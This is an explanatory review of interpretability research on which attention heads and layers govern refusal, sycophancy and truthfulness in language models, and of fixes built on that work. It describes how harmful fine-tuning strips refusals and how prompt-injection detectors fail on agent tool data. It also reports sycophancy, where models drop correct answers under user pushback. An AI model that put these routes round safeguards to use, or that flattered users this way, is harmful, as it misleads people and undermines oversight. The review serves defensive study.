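Instead, they used the probe to pick 700 training examples from a safety set of about 40,000, choosing those on which the predicted chance of refusal fell furthest. On one set of plain harmful requests, training on those 700 reduced harmful replies from 32% to 5% in an 8-billion-parameter model and from 31% to 3% in a 7-billion-parameter one. Training on the full set reduced them slightly further, to 2.5% and 1%, but lowered scores on a difficult exam-style test by about 2 points, compared with 1 point or less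 for the 700.

This is a practical saving, although the main comparisons are with larger training sets, not with 700 random examples. Finding the heads helped to explain the failure, but the selection needed only the probe, so a developer could apply the fix without knowing which heads were involved.

### Self-repair

Srivastava and Panda (2026) found evidence against the idea that a few heads are critical to refusals. In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, they silenced up to 20 top-ranked heads in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and at most one of the 39 to 50 refusals tested in each model changed.

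One possible explanation is that other parts of the model compensated for the missing heads. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observed such self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. They gave the model factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced one attention layer's output with that layer's output from an unrelated prompt. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the right answer. Certain late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less. Google DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, so its training had not prepared it to work with missing parts.

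For a single head, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the effect as follows:

self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but silencing it lowers that score by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has compensated for more than half of the head's contribution.

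Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on ordinary text in several families of models, mainly for heads in later layers. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. The model occasionally did better without the head.

Perhaps 30% of the effect comes from rescaling, which doesn't require any other head or neuron to change what it does. Before computing the final scores, a model divides the activation by its size. Silencing a head usually makes the activation smaller, so everything that remains is slightly larger after the division. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to a token's score of 15, silencing it leaves 14.5. If the rescaling enlarges that by 2%, the score becomes 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5.

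Other components do change when heads are silenced, and they can make up for some of the loss. In the previous section's task, where a small model completes a sentence about John and Mary, researchers can silence the heads that copy the right name. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the resulting self-repair to two heads that normally lower that name's score. With less copying to counteract, they lower it less.

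Ablating a head by setting its output to zero can distort the rescaling more than replacing that output with the head's output on other text. Srivastava and Panda set outputs to zero, so some compensation of this kind is plausible in their experiment.

### What explains the conflicting results?

Refusals can also survive the loss of a head without self-repair. Suppose a model scores refusing 6 points higher than complying, and ten heads each contribute 1 point to that gap. Removing one head leaves a gap of 5, so the model still refuses even if no other component compensates. Removing seven makes it comply. Testing the heads one at a time would wrongly suggest that none of them matters.

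An experiment in Frank's *How Alignment Routes* (2026) is consistent with this. Frank intervened on different groups of heads in Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion weights and 768 heads, and had people judge the replies to harmful requests.

| Heads affected | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| One | 32 |
| Five in one layer | 30 |
| Seven in another layer | 30 |
| Ten across several layers | 8 |
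| A mixed group of 26 | 14 |

The samples are small, but the drop to 8 is far too large to be due to chance. In this model, about 1% of the heads together strongly influenced refusal, though no single head or layer was decisive. Frank's choice of heads also mattered more than their number, since the group of 26 had less effect than the group of ten.

Frank also looked for compensation by silencing one early head in Qwen3-8B. Five of the six later heads tested then contributed less to refusal, and one contributed more. In Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, one later head also contributed more. Self-repair therefore probably occurs in refusals as well, but most of the later heads in these tests contributed less. These results don't measure how much self-repair occurred in Srivastava and Panda's experiment.

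The scoring method is a stronger explanation. Srivastava and Panda ranked heads by how strongly the heads attended to the system prompt, not by how much they affected refusal. A head can attend closely to the system prompt without being needed for a refusal. Attention-based rankings can still be informative. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) identified heads that attended to an empty reasoning section, and intervening on those heads confirmed that they supported refusal. But an attention-based ranking needs this kind of intervention test before its top heads can be called critical.

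Scores that seem more relevant also disagree with one another. Zhou and colleagues found their important heads mainly in early layers, while Huang and colleagues found theirs in middle and later layers. This may be partly because the refusal-direction score measures what a head writes directly, and a head that triggers other heads may write very little. In Qwen3-8B, the head with the strongest evidence of triggering refusal ranked only 292nd out of 1,152 by its direct contribution to the output.

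How researchers silence a head can matter just as much. Zhou and colleagues compared two methods in Llama-2. One flattened the head's attention, so that it averaged over all earlier tokens, and the other shrank the head's output almost to nothing. For heads chosen over a whole test set, flattening raised the share of harmful requests the model answered by 68 percentage points on average, while shrinking raised it by 2. The two methods also produced top-ten lists of heads that barely overlapped.

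Zhou and colleagues conclude that the heads extract information needed for refusal, and that redundancy compensates for the loss when only their output is shrunk. But a head with flattened attention still writes to the residual stream, and this unusual signal may instead be disrupting later layers, even if the model could manage without the head. Under either explanation, the small effect of shrinking the output agrees with Srivastava and Panda's result, since they also removed outputs.

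The choice of model can't fully explain the conflicting results. Huang and colleagues and Srivastava and Panda both tested Llama-3 8B, but removing the outputs of selected heads had a large effect in the first study and almost none in the second. Huang and colleagues, however, removed more heads and selected them separately for each prompt. Results do vary between models. On the test set where flattening and shrinking differed by 66 points for Llama-2, they had nearly equal effects for Vicuna. In Gemma-2-2B, intervening on several groups of heads at once changed only one refusal in 30.

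Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from how researchers choose and silence heads. Self-repair may add to it, but how much is unknown. The evidence favours a modest version of the original claim, that refusal in some small models depends heavily on a small percentage of heads spread over several layers. It doesn't show that one head is generally responsible.

### Evidence from larger models

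The largest model in which researchers have looked for such heads is Qwen2.5-72B, which has 72 billion weights. It was one of 12 models that Frank screened using harmful requests and politically sensitive questions. Frank found candidate heads in every model, but individual heads had less influence in larger models. To measure a head's influence, Frank weakened it and recorded how much this raised the per-token log-probability of the answer that the model gives to a similar but uncontroversial prompt. For the strongest head, the effect fell from 0.91 in Qwen2.5-7B to 0.02 in Qwen2.5-72B, and from 1.42 in Phi-4-mini to 0.08 in the 14-billion-weight Phi-4. Two other pairs of models showed the same trend, though in one of them the effect fell only from 0.14 to 0.11.

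These are internal measurements, and Frank did not test whether intervening on heads in the 72-billion-weight model changed its written replies. Its candidate heads may play a different role from those in small models. Huang and colleagues tested head dropout only on models with up to 8 billion weights. If larger models already spread refusal over more heads, the training may help them less, and a developer would have to look for groups of heads instead of testing them one by one.

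## Have findings about attention heads repaired other faults?

Researchers have used the same approach on faults other than failed refusals. They look for a few components that seem responsible, usually attention heads, and then change or monitor them. Early results looked strong, but prompting or ordinary training often worked nearly as well or better. One detector did little better than chance on AI agents.

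### Shifting heads towards true answers

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) studied falsehoods that a model seemed able to avoid. LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, often repeated popular misconceptions on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions designed to elicit them. Probes on the model's activations told true answers from false ones with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than the model's rate of true answers. That gap probably overstates the model's knowledge, since a probe that guesses is right half the time.

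To find the relevant heads, the researchers trained a separate probe on the output of each of the model's 1,024 heads. Many of these probes did no better than guessing, but the best reached 83%. The researchers then chose the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted their outputs while the model wrote its answer. If o is a head's output, the shifted output is

o′ = o + αsr

Here r is the direction from the head's average output on false answers to its average output on true ones, s is the standard deviation of its outputs along that direction, and α is the steering strength, which was 15 in the main test. If s is 0.1, the output moves by 15 × 0.1 = 1.5, which is far more than it normally varies. The shift is the same for every token, so a developer can store it in the model's weights and run the model with almost no extra computation.

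A model could score perfectly on truthfulness by always declining to comment. The main score is therefore the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. In the comparison below, each method could use about 40 of the questions as examples. Few-shot prompting means putting solved examples in the prompt.

| Method | True answers | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 31.6% | 30.5% |
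| Fine-tuning | 47.1% | 36.1% |
| Shifting 48 heads | 49.1% | 43.5% |
| Few-shot prompting | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Prompting and shifting heads | 53.5% | 51.4% |

The intervention did better than fine-tuning but worse than a good prompt, and adding it to that prompt gained only 2 points. It had a larger effect on two chat models derived from LLaMA-7B, raising the combined score from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca and from 51.5% to 74.0% in Vicuna. For these two models, Li and colleagues used more of the questions and didn't report a comparison with prompting.

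Selecting which heads to shift improved the results. When the researchers shifted every head, the best combined score was 35.4%, compared with 42.3% for selected heads in the same test. Shifting along a random direction had almost no effect.

The shift had noticeable side effects. In LLaMA-7B, the prediction error on ordinary web text rose from 2.16 to 2.48. The share of informative answers fell from about 97% to 89%, calculated by dividing the combined score by the share of true answers. But the shift also improved accuracy by 1.5 to 4.7 points on three sets of questions other than the benchmark that supplied the directions.

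Later researchers kept the method as a standard comparison. *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025) includes it in tests on models with up to 13 billion weights. Newer scores aren't strictly comparable with the original ones because OpenAI no longer offers the GPT-3 models that graded the answers, as *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (2025) notes.

A single general direction for truth may also be the wrong target. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares directions for truth in particular domains with a general one in a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Moving activations along most of the domain-specific directions helped the model to separate correct from incorrect answers, while moving them along the general direction made it worse at this. The interventions did very little when the model initially favoured the wrong answer. They seem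 to strengthen correct answers that the model already favours, which would limit their use when it strongly favours a wrong one.

A related method has worked on newer models. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) reports that "truthful heads" persist across related models, and that using them improved every newly tested model of 8 to 9 billion weights. In a medical model that reads images, accuracy on questions about CT scans rose from 48.8% to 55.0%. If heads keep their roles, developers could search for them once and reuse the results across a family of models.

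### Retraining only the heads behind sycophancy

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, studied a simple form of it. They asked a model a question, told it they didn't think its answer was right, and asked if it was sure. Llama-2-13B, a Meta chat model with 13 billion weights, wrongly admitted a mistake almost every time and abandoned 81% of its correct answers.

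To find the heads responsible, the researchers used path patching, a version of activation patching. They wrote a second prompt in which the user agreed with the answer, copied one head's output from that run into the run with the challenge, and held all the other components at their original values. They measured how much this changed the model's preference for an apology over "Yes, I'm sure". This captures only a head's direct effect on the output, not its effect through later heads.

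The most influential head in Llama-2-13B changed the preference by only 5.1%, but about 4% of the heads had a notable effect. As the researchers disabled the top-ranked heads one after another, apologies fell from 100% to 18% of replies. These heads also gave the user's challenge about three times as much attention as other heads did.

The fix, pinpoint tuning, trains only the selected heads and freezes the rest of the model. Chen and colleagues selected 32 heads in the 7-billion-weight models, 64 in Llama-2-13B and 192 in Llama-2-70B. The training examples showed a model defending its correct answers and revising its wrong ones. The researchers also fine-tuned all the weights on the same examples. Each cell below gives the model's scores before tuning, after full fine-tuning and after pinpoint tuning, in that order.

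| Model | Correct answers kept after a challenge | Maths problems | Coding problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 21%, 80%, 80% | 25%, 15%, 24% | 16%, 2%, 18% |
| Llama-2 13B | 19%, 84%, 87% | 34%, 25%, 35% | 23%, 18%, 21% |
| Llama-2 70B | 24%, 86%, 91% | 50%, 45%, 51% | 38%, 9%, 37% |
| Mistral 7B | 64%, 78%, 85% | 43%, 32%, 44% | 29%, 20%, 36% |

Pinpoint tuning reduced sycophancy at least as much as full fine-tuning and did far less damage to other abilities. It also worked on a model with 70 billion weights, which is unusually large for research on individual heads. The tuned models could still correct mistakes when challenged. Llama-2-13B was right on 47.0% of questions before the challenge and 47.6% afterwards, even though it gave up some correct answers, so it must have corrected some wrong ones.

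But full fine-tuning is a weak comparison, because other training methods change the model less. When Chen and colleagues trained 64 random heads in Llama-2-13B, the model kept 74% of its correct answers on average. Training random heads gave 55 of the 68 points of improvement, and choosing the right heads added the other 13. LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, reached 80% without any search for heads, and its maths score was slightly higher than that of pinpoint tuning. Restricting LoRA to the selected heads raised the 80% to 86%, so the search helped, but standard LoRA gave most of the benefit.

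Both kinds of tuning only slightly reduced another form of sycophancy. On survey questions about philosophy, politics and language research, the original Llama-2-13B matched the user's stated opinion 83.5% of the time. Pinpoint tuning reduced this to 81.3% and full fine-tuning to 80.7%.

### Steering, prompting and ordinary training against sycophancy

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) combined the two ideas by shifting selected heads away from a sycophancy direction. They tested two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, and compared the method with a system prompt telling the model to stay truthful and not agree with false statements. The table shows how often each model dropped a correct answer after a challenge.

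| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 51.7% | 40.7% |
| System prompt | 37.5% | 40.7% |
| Random shift of the same heads | 42.7% | 45.1% |
| Shift away from sycophancy | 25.0% | 34.4% |

Steering was more effective than the prompt at stopping models from giving in, but the prompt also made their first answers more accurate, which steering mostly didn't. After the challenge, Llama's overall accuracy was only slightly higher with steering (49.3%) than with the prompt (48.2%). The difference was clearer in Gemma, at 53.6% with steering and 48.1% with the prompt.

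Genadi and colleagues also tried the truthful direction from Li and colleagues' method. This made Gemma's answers more accurate but did not change the rate of sycophantic reversals. A developer who used that method to fix untruthful answers would still need a separate fix for sycophancy.

The largest study of sycophancy heads suggests that developers can reduce sycophancy without finding these heads. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) examined 12 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. In each model, many of the heads that responded most strongly to a user's false belief also responded most strongly to false statements in general. The models apparently detected the user's error even when their answers agreed with it.

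Silencing these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% and left factual accuracy almost unchanged. Chen and colleagues saw the opposite effect, but they ranked heads by how strongly each one pushed the model to apologise. The heads Pandey identified seem to help a model resist pressure. Both groups could call their heads "sycophancy heads", so a developer would need to test what silencing the heads does before using either list.

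In models with about 70 billion parameters, silencing the shared heads no longer had a reliable effect, probably because other components carried the same information. Single heads also have less influence on refusal in larger models. Pinpoint tuning may avoid this problem because it only needs heads that can change the behaviour, even if the behaviour doesn't depend on them.

Pandey then looked at how ordinary training affects sycophancy. Meta had updated the training of its 70-billion-weight Llama model between versions 3.1 and 3.3, and sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%. In a controlled experiment, Pandey used LoRA to train two smaller models on 1,000 pairs of better and worse answers, without targeting the heads. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B.

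The shared heads remained after training. In the updated Llama model, removing the sycophancy direction from the activations raised sycophancy by 27 points, compared with 10.5 points before the update. Pandey suggests that some prompts might also bring the old behaviour back, but did not test such prompts. Perhaps the heads should remain, because they carry a signal that a statement is false, which an honest model needs.

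Some newer work edits individual neurons instead of heads. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports that doubling the activations of ten neurons in Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, raised the share of false premises it corrected from 44% to 72% on 50 new prompts. On 200 TruthfulQA questions, the rate rose from 49% to 63%. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) extends pinpoint tuning by training only the neurons that a probe links to sycophancy.

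### Patching the failure on repeated words

When asked to repeat one word many times, some language models eventually start producing unrelated text. Earlier researchers had found that this could expose passages from ChatGPT's training data. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced the failure to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive far more attention than their content warrants.

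The first token of a text is normally a sink, which is useful because a head's attention has to add up to 100%. When no other token is relevant to a head, the sink absorbs the head's attention and adds little to the result.

The model must first detect which token starts the sequence. In Llama-2, heads in the first layer attend more strongly to tokens that differ from the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself, and the resulting output marks it as first. One or two neurons in an early feed-forward layer detect this mark and add very large values to the token's activation. Heads in later layers then attend strongly to it.

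Repetition confuses the first step. For the last copy of a repeated word, a head computes

output = (1 − c) × information from other words + c × information from the repeated word

where c is the share of attention on the copies. These models use position only to decide where to attend, so in the first layer every copy supplies the same information. As the copies accumulate, c approaches 1 and the output approaches what the word would produce on its own. The next layers can no longer distinguish the repeated word from a first token, so the neurons turn its copies into sinks as well. Yona and colleagues proved the convergence mathematically and observed it in Llama-2.

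To find the neurons, they ranked candidates by how much each added to the first token's activation, then set the top-ranked ones to zero and checked whether the unusually large activations shrank. This identified one or two neurons in each of four models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

The patch leaves the first token alone, because permanently setting the neurons to zero would also remove the useful sink at the start of the text. It records each neuron's value at the second token, where no sink should form, and uses that value at every later token, including those the model generates. This takes a few lines of code and no training.

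In the published examples, the patched model continued to repeat the word correctly. Yona and colleagues did not report how often the patch works over a large set of prompts. On five standard tests, the scores of three patched models changed by between −1.8 and +1.0 percentage points. Mistral-7B's scores fell on all five tests, by 0.5 to 1.1 points, so the patch may slightly reduce that model's general performance.

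Here the explanation led directly to the fix, because it identified the value to change and a safe replacement. It also gave a reason not to rely on a filter that blocks long repetitions instead, since other inputs can trigger the same neurons. Yona and colleagues didn't compare the patch with fine-tuning, though, and a developer would have to find the right neurons again in each model. The way the first layer detects the first token was specific to Llama-2, and some repeated words never created sinks. The patch also doesn't fix this type of network's underlying difficulty in distinguishing long repetitions.

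### Detecting prompt injection from attention

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as an email or a web page. The model may then follow those instructions instead of the user's. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) found that certain heads attend less to the original instruction during an attack and more to the hidden one. The method detects attacks by measuring this shift and rejects suspicious inputs, but it leaves the model just as vulnerable to any attack it misses.

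To choose the heads, they had GPT-4 write 30 ordinary sentences and made an attacked copy of each by adding a basic injection. For every head, they measured how much attention the last token of the input paid to the original instruction. They kept a head only if

normal mean − 4 × normal spread > attacked mean + 4 × attacked spread

where the spread is the standard deviation. Suppose a head's attention to the instruction averages 60% on normal sentences, with a spread of 3 points, and 20% on attacked ones, with a spread of 4. Then 60 − 12 = 48 is greater than 20 + 16 = 36, and the head passes. Only about 0.3% of the heads passed in Llama-3 8B, which is roughly three. The detector averages the attention of the selected heads and flags the input if the average falls below a threshold.

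Hung and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Attention Tracker scored 0.97 to 1.00 on two sets of short prompts in five models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights. Two existing detectors trained on large collections of attacks scored between 0.69 and 0.97. Choosing heads mattered here too, since averaging over all heads in Llama-3 8B reduced the score from 0.986 to 0.821 on one set.

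The researchers expected the same heads to work on other kinds of data. Kawasaki and Lee (2026) tested this on the same five models in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, using attacks hidden in material that AI agents read. They also built an alternative that uses every head and learns from examples how much to weight each one. The table shows average AUROC.

| Test | Training examples | Attention Tracker | Learned weights |
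|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | Simple generated sentences | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Emails to an assistant | Simple generated sentences | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| InjecAgent (agents using tools) | Simple generated sentences | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| AgentDojo (agents in banking and Slack tasks) | Simple generated sentences | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| AgentDojo | AgentDojo | 0.62 | 0.94 |

On AgentDojo, Attention Tracker performed close to chance, even when Kawasaki and Lee chose its heads using AgentDojo examples. AgentDojo's attacks sit inside long, structured tool results, where different heads seem to matter. In Qwen2-1.5B, about 42% of heads paid more attention to the user's instruction during an attack, and Attention Tracker is designed to ignore such heads. The AgentDojo test used only 51 examples, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the small test set alone can't explain the gap between 0.62 and 0.94.

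A simpler classifier did nearly as well as the learned weights when it had the right training examples. Kawasaki and Lee trained it on the activations of each model's last layer, without using attention, and it reached an AUROC of 0.91 on AgentDojo. When they trained it on the other datasets, its AgentDojo score fell to between 0.54 and 0.59. The learned weights transferred only slightly better, scoring 0.62 to 0.65. For this kind of agent, good examples seem to matter more than the choice of heads. AUROC does not measure how many false alarms a developer should expect at a particular threshold.

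Attention Tracker can also require much more memory. It needs no extra run of the model, but it does need the attention weights, and *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) points out that the fast software that normally computes attention doesn't return them. In Kawasaki and Lee's measurements, using slower software that returns them raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for a 2,048-token input, while the simpler classifier needed 2.2. They suggest that saving only the last token's attention could reduce memory use.

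Long inputs also cause problems for the detector. *AttnTrace* (2025) reports that the best threshold changes with text length, and that the detector ran out of memory on a data-centre GPU until the researchers split the text into chunks of 2,000 words. Newer model designs may also restrict the method. In the recent Qwen model that *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* examines, only one layer in four uses full attention, so the detector can choose its heads from only ten layers.

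## Does finding the layer that matters show where to intervene?

Some researchers look for the layers that matter to a behaviour, instead of the attention heads. A model with 8 billion weights typically has 32 layers, so testing every layer takes far less work than testing 1,000 heads. The researchers then protect or edit those layers, which assumes that the layer where a behaviour shows up is also the right place to change it. In experiments on both facts and refusals, this assumption has often been false.

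### A band of layers that separates harmful requests

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, looked for the point where a model starts to process harmful and harmless requests differently. They compared the activations at the last token of two prompts by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

Here |x| is the length of the activation x. A similarity of 1 means the two activations point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Some pairs had two harmless prompts, and others had one harmless and one harmful prompt. In the middle layers, a gap opened between the two kinds of pair. For example, if harmless pairs have a similarity of 0.9 and mixed pairs 0.8, the typical angles are 26 and 37 degrees, a gap of 11 degrees.

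This gives only a rough location. Safety training also makes models refuse some harmless questions, such as how to kill a computer process, and the researchers used these mistaken refusals to find where the band starts and ends. According to Baek's seminar slides on the paper, they multiplied the weights of a candidate band by a number above 1 and widened the band one layer at a time. Adding a safety-related layer increased the mistaken refusals, while adding an unrelated layer weakened the effect. The bands they found were layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B, 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7B, 6 to 11 in Gemma-2B and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini.

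Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data look harmless. The proposed fix is to freeze this band during fine-tuning, so that training changes only the other layers. According to Baek, models with frozen bands gave far fewer harmful replies than fully fine-tuned ones and did about as well on the new task.

### Freezing the band against harmful training data

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, repeated the freeze on the same four models with a harsher test, fine-tuning each model on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. For comparison, they also froze an equally wide band higher up in the model. The table shows the share of replies to new harmful requests that a classifier judged unsafe, as a range over three training runs.

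| Model | Before fine-tuning | Nothing frozen | Published band frozen | Other band frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0–1% | 92–99% | 90–99% | 94–98% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 63–97% | 81–90% | 81–86% |
| Gemma-2B | 3–7% | 85–95% | 66–80% | 78–97% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0% | 86–96% | 78–97% | 94–96% |

Freezing the published band gave little protection, and it looked somewhat better than freezing other layers only in Gemma-2B. Explicit refusals fell from more than 92% of replies to between 0% and 19%. The training data differed, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the original results. Lee and colleagues describe the original tests as using ordinary instructions and backdoor data, which teaches a model to misbehave when a trigger appears. Baek's slides also list a test with openly harmful data, so the accounts differ on how severe the original tests were.

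Lee and colleagues then located the damage themselves in six models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They ran each original model and its fine-tuned version on the same text, and copied the original's activations at one layer into the fine-tuned model for every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying at layer 12 restored at most 5% of refusals, but copying at layer 15 restored 77% to 91%. The damage therefore seemed to be in the layers up to about 15.

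They froze layers 0 to 17, more than half of the model, and repeated the fine-tuning. The model still refused at most 1% of harmful requests. When they searched for the damage again, they could restore refusals only by copying activations at layer 27 or 28. Training had disabled the same behaviour by changing later layers. In the other five models, explicit refusals also stayed close to zero.

In all six models, the freeze did reduce the share of replies that the classifier labeled unsafe. In OLMo-2-13B, for instance, the share fell from 89–95% to 23–63%. Many of the replies repeated the request and called it illegal or unethical, without refusing outright.

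The choice of layers mattered when there were very few harmful examples. After training on five of them, Llama-3.1-8B refused 91% to 96% of harmful requests with the located layers frozen, 16% to 24% with the same number of other layers frozen, and at most 5% with nothing frozen. The protection had collapsed by 25 examples. It also worked when five harmful examples were mixed into 95 ordinary ones, but mostly failed with 15 harmful examples. A company that fine-tunes models for customers could therefore use the freeze against accidental contamination, but not against a customer who deliberately adds harmful data.

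Freezing other layers can also work against a small amount of data. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports a test on Llama-2-7B with ten examples designed to change the model's identity. Freezing the first six layers, just below the published safety band, reduced successful jailbreaks from 99.8% to 1.15%. Freezing only the first three reduced them to 79.6%.

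### Editing early layers to stop jailbreaks

A developer can also change the layers that seem important for safety. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) removed groups of consecutive layers and recorded which removals led a model to answer harmful requests. The layers involved were most often early ones, 2 to 6 in Mistral-7B and 4 to 6 in Llama-2-7B. The researchers edited these along with layers 13 to 15, which had played little part in refusals, so that more of the model would contribute to the defence.

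The edit also needs a target. Zhao and colleagues took the activation at each layer during a successful jailbreak and applied the model's final scoring step to it, as if that layer were the last. They then calculated

toxic score = score of the harmful reply's token / highest score of any token

If a layer gives "Sorry" 0.6 and "Sure" 0.4, and the model goes on to say "Sure", the layer's toxic score is 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. Layers that averaged above 0.5 became targets. In both models, the researchers used layers 29 to 31. They did not edit these late layers directly. Instead, they changed the earlier layers until the activations arriving at each target layer favoured a safe reply, by minimising

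loss = −log P(safe reply | harmful prompt, activation at the target layer)

The edit reduced the success rates of five kinds of jailbreak on Mistral-7B from between 85% and 100% to between 8% and 13%. On Llama-2-7B, which was already better protected, success rates fell from between 2% and 43% to below 1%. The models' ordinary ability declined only slightly. On MT-Bench, which scores conversational quality out of 10, Mistral fell from 7.26 to 7.08 and Llama from 6.55 to 6.48.

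Zhao and colleagues also edited different sets of layers in Mistral. The averages below are for four of the jailbreaks.

| Layers edited | Average jailbreak success | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 7.26 |
| 4 | 21% | 6.94 |
| 13 | 25% | 7.13 |
| 26 | 87% | 7.04 |
| 2–9 | 9% | 6.64 |
| 2–6 and 13–15 | 11% | 7.08 |
| 2–6 and 26–28 | 24% | 6.78 |

The choice of layer matters, since editing layer 26 did very little. But editing layer 13 worked nearly as well as editing layer 4 and did less damage to the model's abilities, even though the search hadn't identified layer 13 as a safety layer. The search helped to find a good region, but layers it didn't identify can also be worth editing.

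The training target may have mattered more than the choice of layers. When Zhao and colleagues used LoRA to train only the safety layers on the final reply, most jailbreaks still worked. Applying LoRA to the whole model with the same data left jailbreak success rates between 34% and 71%, though more data narrowed the gap. The researchers tested a fixed set of attacks and didn't report fine-tuning the edited models afterwards, so it is unclear how long the protection would last.

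### Locating a fact and rewriting it

The clearest evidence against using localization to choose where to edit comes from work on facts, which are easier to test than refusals. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights.

Causal tracing uses a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". In a normal run, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%. The researcher then adds random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle", which lowers the probability to 0.1%. Finally, the researcher repeats the noisy run but restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers for one token, and measures how much of the lost probability returns:

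tracing effect = (P restored − P noisy) / (P original − P noisy)

If restoring layers 4 to 8 raises the probability to 46.2%, the effect is 0.5. A large effect suggests that those layers carry the information that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

To change facts, Hase and colleagues used several methods, including one called ROME. ROME treats the last step of a feed-forward layer as a kind of lookup table. That step multiplies the neurons' activations, k, by a matrix of weights, W. ROME changes the matrix to

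W′ = W + uvᵀ

so the new output is

W′k = Wk + (v · k)u

The vector v responds to the subject, and u is the change needed to produce the new answer. If v · k is 1 for the Space Needle and 0.02 for an unrelated building, the edit changes the output for the unrelated building only 2% as much as the output for the Space Needle. A researcher can therefore make the model output that the Space Needle is in Paris while leaving other facts mostly unchanged.

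The researchers edited each fact at nine different layers and scored each edit by

rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

where P is the probability of the new, false answer. If tracing identified the best place to edit, layers with a large tracing effect should have had higher scores. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. Knowing which layer the researchers had edited explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding each fact's tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

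ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. Hase and colleagues therefore tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. A developer would have done better using the same early-to-middle layer every time than following the tracing result for each fact.

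### How a layer can matter without being the best place to edit

These results are compatible because a transformer adds each layer's output to a running total. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override information from another. Suppose layers 16 to 20 normally raise the score for "Seattle" by 4 points. An edit at layer 6 that eventually raises "Paris" by 10 points will change the answer, even though the later layers still contain the original fact. Causal tracing shows where the information passes through the model on a normal run. Someone editing the model needs to know where a change would have the desired effect, and there may be many such places.

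This redundancy makes a behaviour easier to edit but harder to protect, because an edit needs only one layer from which it can change the behaviour, while a freeze has to cover every layer from which training could undo it. Layer-specific editing can therefore work in Zhao and colleagues' experiments while freezing fails in Lee and colleagues', even if both groups correctly found layers that matter for refusals.

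For the same reason, a successful edit is weak evidence that a behaviour is located where the edit was made. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this with Inference-Time Intervention, the method from the previous section that shifts selected heads to make answers more truthful. With the original shifts, 16 heads chosen by probes did much better than 16 random heads. But when they used training to find the best edit for each set, the random heads often did just as well. They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of these edits each worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, though none of the five heads had a high probe score.

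Reading information from a model is also a separate problem from finding where to intervene. Lee and colleagues trained probes to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, and the probes still worked fairly well after harmful fine-tuning, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.995. Probes on base models, which had never learned to refuse, scored 0.91 to 0.94, compared with 0.95 to 0.98 for their safety-trained versions, so most of the separation existed before safety training. Li, Yao and colleagues, who used cosine similarity, did not see the same gap in base models and inferred that safety training had created it. The results can differ because cosine similarity compares whole activations, while a probe can use one small but consistent difference.

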